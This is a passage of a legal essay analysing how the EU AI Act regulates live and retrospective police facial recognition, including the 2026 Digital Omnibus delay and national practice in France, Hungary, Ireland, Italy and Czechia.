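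They argue that none of the sixteen offences in Annex II has a common European definition. When they wrote, for example, some states treated lack of consent as an element of rape and others did not. Germany and Spain had made the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court punishable under their own law, while Italy had not. Police could therefore search live for a suspect in one country when the same act would not justify a search in another. This is an overstatement in one respect, because a 2017 EU directive, which the Commission cites, defines terrorist offences. Different definitions also do not always widen the exception, because Italian police cannot invoke a crime that Italy does not punish. The greater danger is that a government could define an offence such as sabotage broadly enough to include disruptive protest, and set the maximum sentence at four years.

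Giannini and Tas are more convincing about the people whom police may look for. Article 5(2) allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Police searching for an abducted child know who that person is, but police trying to prevent a terrorist attack may not. Giannini and Tas fear that police will then identify people who are not formal suspects and whom they have merely "targeted". The European Commission's guidelines partly support this concern. Under them, police need not know who will carry out an attack, and may compare passers-by with a database of the terrorist group's members. In one of the Commission's examples, police know the time and place of the attack, but elsewhere the guidelines allow a search when the place is unclear. Who can be targeted then depends largely on how police decide who belongs to the group.

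Outside terrorism cases, the Commission's reading is far narrower. In one example, police park a van with cameras outside a football stadium and compare the fans with a watchlist of suspected criminals, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people. The Commission considers this illegal, even if some people on the list would qualify individually, because the list is not specific enough and police have no information that any of them will attend. At a city festival, police may look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to expect him there, but they may not scan the crowd in the hope of catching wanted criminals. On this reading, the general watchlist deployments that British police forces tried would be illegal in the EU.

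The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the overlapping limits are deliberate and leave very little room for live identification. It also expects practice to differ between states, because each chooses its own objectives, offences and authorising body. Use would become widespread only if many states passed broad laws and their authorities readily approved requests, and Article 5 requires neither. The exceptions therefore leave most of the ban in place, at least as the Commission reads it. This does not answer Jasserand's critique, because lawmakers can fail to show that a narrow exception is necessary as easily as they can with a broad one.

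### The AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive

Giannini and Tas also argue that the Act could help police get around the LED. Many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had copied Article 10 of the LED into national law, and the European Data Protection Board considers a mere copy too imprecise to authorise the processing of biometric data. But Recital 38 of the AI Act describes the rules on live identification as *lex specialis* to Article 10, a special rule that takes precedence over a general one. Police might then claim that the AI Act permits processing that has no basis in national law.

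The authors point out that police can benefit from the exceptions only through a national law under Article 5(5), which would also provide the missing legal basis for the processing. The European Commission likewise states that Article 5(1)(h) is not itself a legal basis.

In her lecture, Jasserand said that the Act does not supersede the LED. Recital 38 makes that too simple a description of how Article 10 of the LED applies to live identification, but police must still meet the LED's other duties, such as the data protection impact assessment. She added that the rules must comply with the Charter, including its tests of necessity and proportionality. Someone whose face police had scanned under a national law could therefore ask a court whether that law satisfies Article 52(1) of the Charter, and the court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The government would then have to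 show why live identification was strictly necessary, and it could not cite Recital 33 as evidence because the recital contains none.

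## Identification from recorded footage and the first national tests, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk rather than prohibiting it, so police who may not scan a crowd live for a burglar may still search the recordings for him the next day. The special rules for police in Article 26(10) were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027.

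### What Article 26(10) requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching recorded footage need a link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine present or foreseeable threat of an offence, or the search for a specific missing person. Article 26(10) does not require the offence to be serious, whereas police may use live identification to find a suspect only for the serious crimes in Annex II. The rules on recorded footage also apply outside public spaces. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a burglary suspect whom police identify from a camera on private property.

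Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person in recorded footage must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. For a live search, they may ask afterwards only in urgent cases, and within 24 hours. As Giannini and Tas pointed out on Verfassungsblog, the 48-hour option does not depend on urgency. Article 26(10) also does not require the administrative authority to be "independent", as the live rules do, although its decision must be binding and open to review by a court. As worded, the duty to request authorisation does not cover searches for missing people. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

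Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The rules on live identification contain no such exemption. Suppose a shop's camera films a man stabbing a cashier, and nobody recognises him. Police may compare his face with their criminal records database without authorisation. Once they have a name and want to trace him through a week of recordings from the railway station, they need authorisation. Identifying an unknown face is probably the most common reason to search a police database, so the exemption could cover most searches. The Act also doesn't define when an identification stops being "initial", for instance if police find no match in one database and try another.

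Officers must document each use in the police file and make that documentation available to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority on request, leaving out sensitive operational data. For live searches, they must notify both authorities of each one. Police also report annually to both authorities on retrospective use, but Article 26(10) does not provide for the Commission to publish combined figures, which it must do for live use.

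As with live identification, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because the software found a match.

Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded footage, applies without prejudice to Article 10 of the LED, so police must still show strict necessity and have a legal basis for processing biometric data. For live use, Recital 38 gives the AI Act precedence over Article 10. But the Act makes a national law a precondition only for live searches. For recorded footage, it allows member states to adopt stricter laws without requiring them to legislate.

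### The delay to December 2027

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Those systems include RBI, and Article 26 is in Section 3, so the delay covers Article 26(10). The National Law Review also lists law enforcement among the areas affected. The delay does not affect the ban on live identification.

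Police forces that already have a system may get even longer to comply. If a system was in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the public authority using it has until 2 August 2030. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this grace period to further units of the same model. A force that installs a system in 2028 could apparently still benefit if another force had bought the same product a year earlier.

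Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and that governments had been slow to set up national authorities. These are fair reasons to give software developers more time, but they apply poorly to Article 26(10), because a judge does not need a technical standard to decide whether police may search a recording. Until the new dates, the LED and national law remain the main controls on such searches.

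### Is a later search less intrusive?

In her chapter for Menéndez González and Mobilio, Jasserand objects that the Act never justifies treating retrospective identification as less of a risk to fundamental rights than live identification. She finds that the Act provides safeguards for retrospective identification but no evidence that it is strictly necessary. She suggests a political motive for the distinction, since several member states, including France, already had laws that let police search recordings in criminal investigations and so had an interest in keeping the two uses apart. She also raised a practical objection in 2023, reported by Biometric Update, that retrospective use depends on constant recording.

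Suppose 50,000 people pass a station camera in a day, and police have a photograph of one man they want to find. A live system makes a template of every face and compares it with his. If police instead run the day's recording through the software the next morning, it processes the same 50,000 faces. At one wrong match per 10,000 faces, they should expect about five false matches in either case.

The delay affects what happens to those five people. During a live search, officers have minutes to act and may stop all five. The next day, an analyst can look at the images again, check them against other evidence and discard them without anyone being questioned. Police can also search fewer faces. If they know that the man passed within a certain ten minutes, and people pass evenly over a sixteen-hour day, they need to process only about 520 faces. But a later search can also cover earlier days,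 which a live search cannot. If the station keeps its recordings for thirty days and police search them all, the total rises to 1.5 million faces and about 150 false matches.

In some investigations, police compare an unknown face from the recording with a database. They need a template of only that passer-by, not of the other 49,999. If nothing happens at the station that day, they have no reason to analyse the recording. This is the strongest argument for treating live and retrospective identification differently, because a live system processes everyone even on a day without a crime.

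Recital 95, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, supports the same conclusion by calling for searches that are targeted by person, place and period, and based on "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage". However, Article 26(10) does not require a closed data set, and a recital cannot impose that requirement by itself. The argument that police have time to review matches also undermines one of the Act's rules, which lets them ask a judge for authorisation up to 48 hours after starting a search, without giving a reason for the delay. If they have time to check a match carefully, they usually have time to ask before searching.

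Giannini and Tas suggest that retrospective identification could be more intrusive than real-time identification, since police have more data and more time, and that people may stay away from a public event if police could identify them months afterwards. The calculation supports the first claim when police search many hours of stored footage, but not when they search ten minutes of it. The number of hours and cameras is a better measure of the intrusion than the delay. Article 26(10) doesn't limit the hours or the cameras, beyond requiring that each use be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence.

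### France's criminal records database

France had such a system long before the AI Act. A 2012 decree set up the *Traitement des antécédents judiciaires* (TAJ), a national police database of suspects, victims and missing people that includes photographs suitable for facial recognition. In her 2025 lecture, Jasserand said the database held six million images of suspects and victims in 2019, and noted that it also covers people involved in minor offences.

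In 2022 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted the use of facial recognition with the TAJ database in criminal investigations as "absolutely necessary", reasoning that the database held too many images to compare by hand. Jasserand considers this far from the European Data Protection Supervisor's understanding of strict necessity and notes that other scholars have criticised it too.

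The ruling does compare the software with an alternative, which is more than she found in the AI Act. But the court compared two ways of searching the database, when the aim is to find the offender. Police might also find him through witnesses, fingerprints or phone records, and a court testing necessity would have to consider how often those methods work equally well. The argument from volume is also flawed because it makes the software more necessary as the state collects more photographs, so a court that accepts it gives the state no reason to keep the database small.

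The Pelicot case is harder for critics of retrospective use. Dominique Pelicot drugged his wife, Gisèle, and filmed other men raping her at their home. Jasserand states in her slides that police used facial recognition software to identify suspects in the videos. She asks which software they used, on what legal basis, and whether they compared the faces with TAJ. She adds that police had no legal basis for extracting images from social media.

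In this case the crimes were grave, and the footage was limited and showed the offenders themselves, so the intrusion on uninvolved people came mainly from the database. Few cases would have a stronger argument for necessity. Article 26(10) would probably not have required authorisation, because the police were identifying unknown suspects from recordings of the offence. The legal basis that Jasserand asks about would then have to come from French law and the LED, and no judge would check it before the search.

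In March 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose reported that police officers were also using TAJ in the street. According to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, officers photographed people with police phones and compared the faces with the database, which by then held nine million frontal portraits. Disclose considers this illegal because French law reserves TAJ for specially authorised officers during an investigation. It interviewed six people whom police had photographed in Paris, Marseille and Lyon, in some cases without consent. Total TAJ queries rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024, but it is not known how many were unlawful.

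*L'Essor*, a newspaper for the gendarmerie, replied that only judicially authorised officers can access the database and that the data protection authority monitors it. It said the tool reached gendarmes' phones only in 2025, whereas Disclose says police devices have had the software since January 2022. Yet *L'Essor* also described checks on people who aren't carrying identity papers or refuse to show them, so its disagreement is more about whether the practice is legal than whether it happens. The strongest evidence against the police is a 2023 report by their own inspectorate, which said officers "very frequently" used TAJ for identity checks on public streets.

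These checks do not clearly fall into either of the Act's categories, live or retrospective identification. The result arrives while the person is still there, so the search is hardly retrospective. But the ban on live identification covers only remote systems, and a government could argue that a check is not remote because the person facing the officer's phone is actively involved. That argument is weaker when the officer takes the picture without the person's consent.

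### Hungary's assembly law

Hungary changed its law on assemblies in March 2025 to prohibit events that breach a ban in its Child Protection Act, such as Pride marches. People who take part risk a fine, and police can identify them using the country's large network of cameras. Jasserand used the law as a case study in her June 2025 lecture. She asked whether police would identify people live or retrospectively, whether the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act would apply, and whether the law complied with data protection rules and fundamental rights. Her slides do not answer these questions.

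If police matched faces while the marchers were still in the street, that would count as "real-time" identification under the Commission's reading of the term, and none of the ban's three exceptions covers attending a forbidden march. Hungary could still argue that the fine does not punish a criminal offence, so the police have no law enforcement purpose in the Act's sense and the ban does not apply.

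If police waited until the march was over and searched the recordings, the ban on live identification would not apply. Article 26(10), once in force, would require a link to a criminal offence, but a government can create that link by making attendance a crime. A recording of someone at the march might even count as an objective fact directly linked to the offence. In that case, police could use the exemption that suits the Pelicot investigation to identify peaceful demonstrators without authorisation.

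The Charter, the LED's requirement of strict necessity and the *Glukhin* judgment on the Moscow demonstrator would still be obstacles. The judges in *Glukhin* based their decision partly on live use, which Hungary could avoid, but also on the minor nature of the offence.

### Ireland's "biometric analysis"

Ireland has tried to distinguish identifying people from finding them again in recordings. The Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 16 July 2026, lets the Irish police carry out "biometric analysis" of recordings. According to Irish Legal News' *Garda biometric analysis bill published*, this means finding instances of one individual across images or footage without seeking to identify that person. The government plans a separate law for live and retrospective identification. The Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices)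 (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025) left the starting date of the new powers to the justice minister.

*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, published in the newsletter *The Gist*, calls the distinction spurious and a way to escape Article 26(10). It quotes the minister telling the upper house that the bill made its own distinction "irrespective of what the AI Act says".

The European Commission's guidance partly supports the Irish government. Under its examples, software that follows people through material from a crime scene is not high-risk, even if it compares faces, as long as police use only material directly linked to the scene and do not match anyone against an outside database. But the Irish law also lets officers look for someone they already suspect. If they bring in a photograph of the suspect from elsewhere and find the same face in the footage, they have established who the person in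 the footage is, regardless of the legal term for the process.

*The Gist*'s assumption that Article 26(10) binds the Gardaí is less well supported. Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage* notes that not all of the Act's policing rules automatically apply to Ireland. In any case, Article 26(10) does not yet apply anywhere.

*The Gist* also objects to an amendment that the government introduced in the upper house shortly before the summer recess. In their own investigations, the Gardaí may use biometric analysis only for offences punishable by at least five years in prison, for state security or for missing people. The amendment lets them use it for any criminal offence when they cooperate with another law enforcement agency. *The Gist* warns that foreign forces will send footage to Ireland to avoid asking a judge at home. It gives no example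 of a force doing so, and a force that used the results would remain subject to its own data protection law. Still, the amendment does lower the threshold, and it is difficult to see why a minor offence should justify the analysis only when a foreign force is involved.

The Department of Justice promised that the technology would save "thousands of hours", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Government backs bill on biometric technology* (2025). This resembles the French argument from volume. Under the Supervisor's method, saving staff time does not establish necessity.

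### Live systems in Italy and Czechia

Live identification has also moved from law to deployment. Italy switched it on in the autumn of 2026, as McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

In Czechia, the dispute concerns airport cameras that police had used since 2018. The government approved a bill to legalise facial recognition at international airports, and Hynek Trojánek of the digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium criticised it in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*. His main objection is that a court could authorise police to search for "predefined categories of persons" without naming each person. Approving a whole category fits poorly with Recital 35 of the AI Act, which calls for an "express and specific authorisation" of each live use (European Commission, *Recital 35*), and with Article 5(2), which refers to a specifically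 targeted individual.

The government shortened how long police could keep unrecognised visitors' data from 90 days to 30. But a live system that stores everyone's data for a month still gives police material for later searches, so the distinction between live and retrospective use protects travellers very little.

In *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, the Czech lawyer Preuss (2026) has since described what he calls the first decision to apply the Act's authorisation rules. He reports that the deciding authority examined the limits on place and time, the safeguards, and whether less invasive means could achieve the purpose. Jasserand wanted lawmakers to answer this last question for the whole category of use. Preuss does not name the authority or the place, or say whether the authority approved the system, so his account is evidence of what it examined but not of how strict it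 was.
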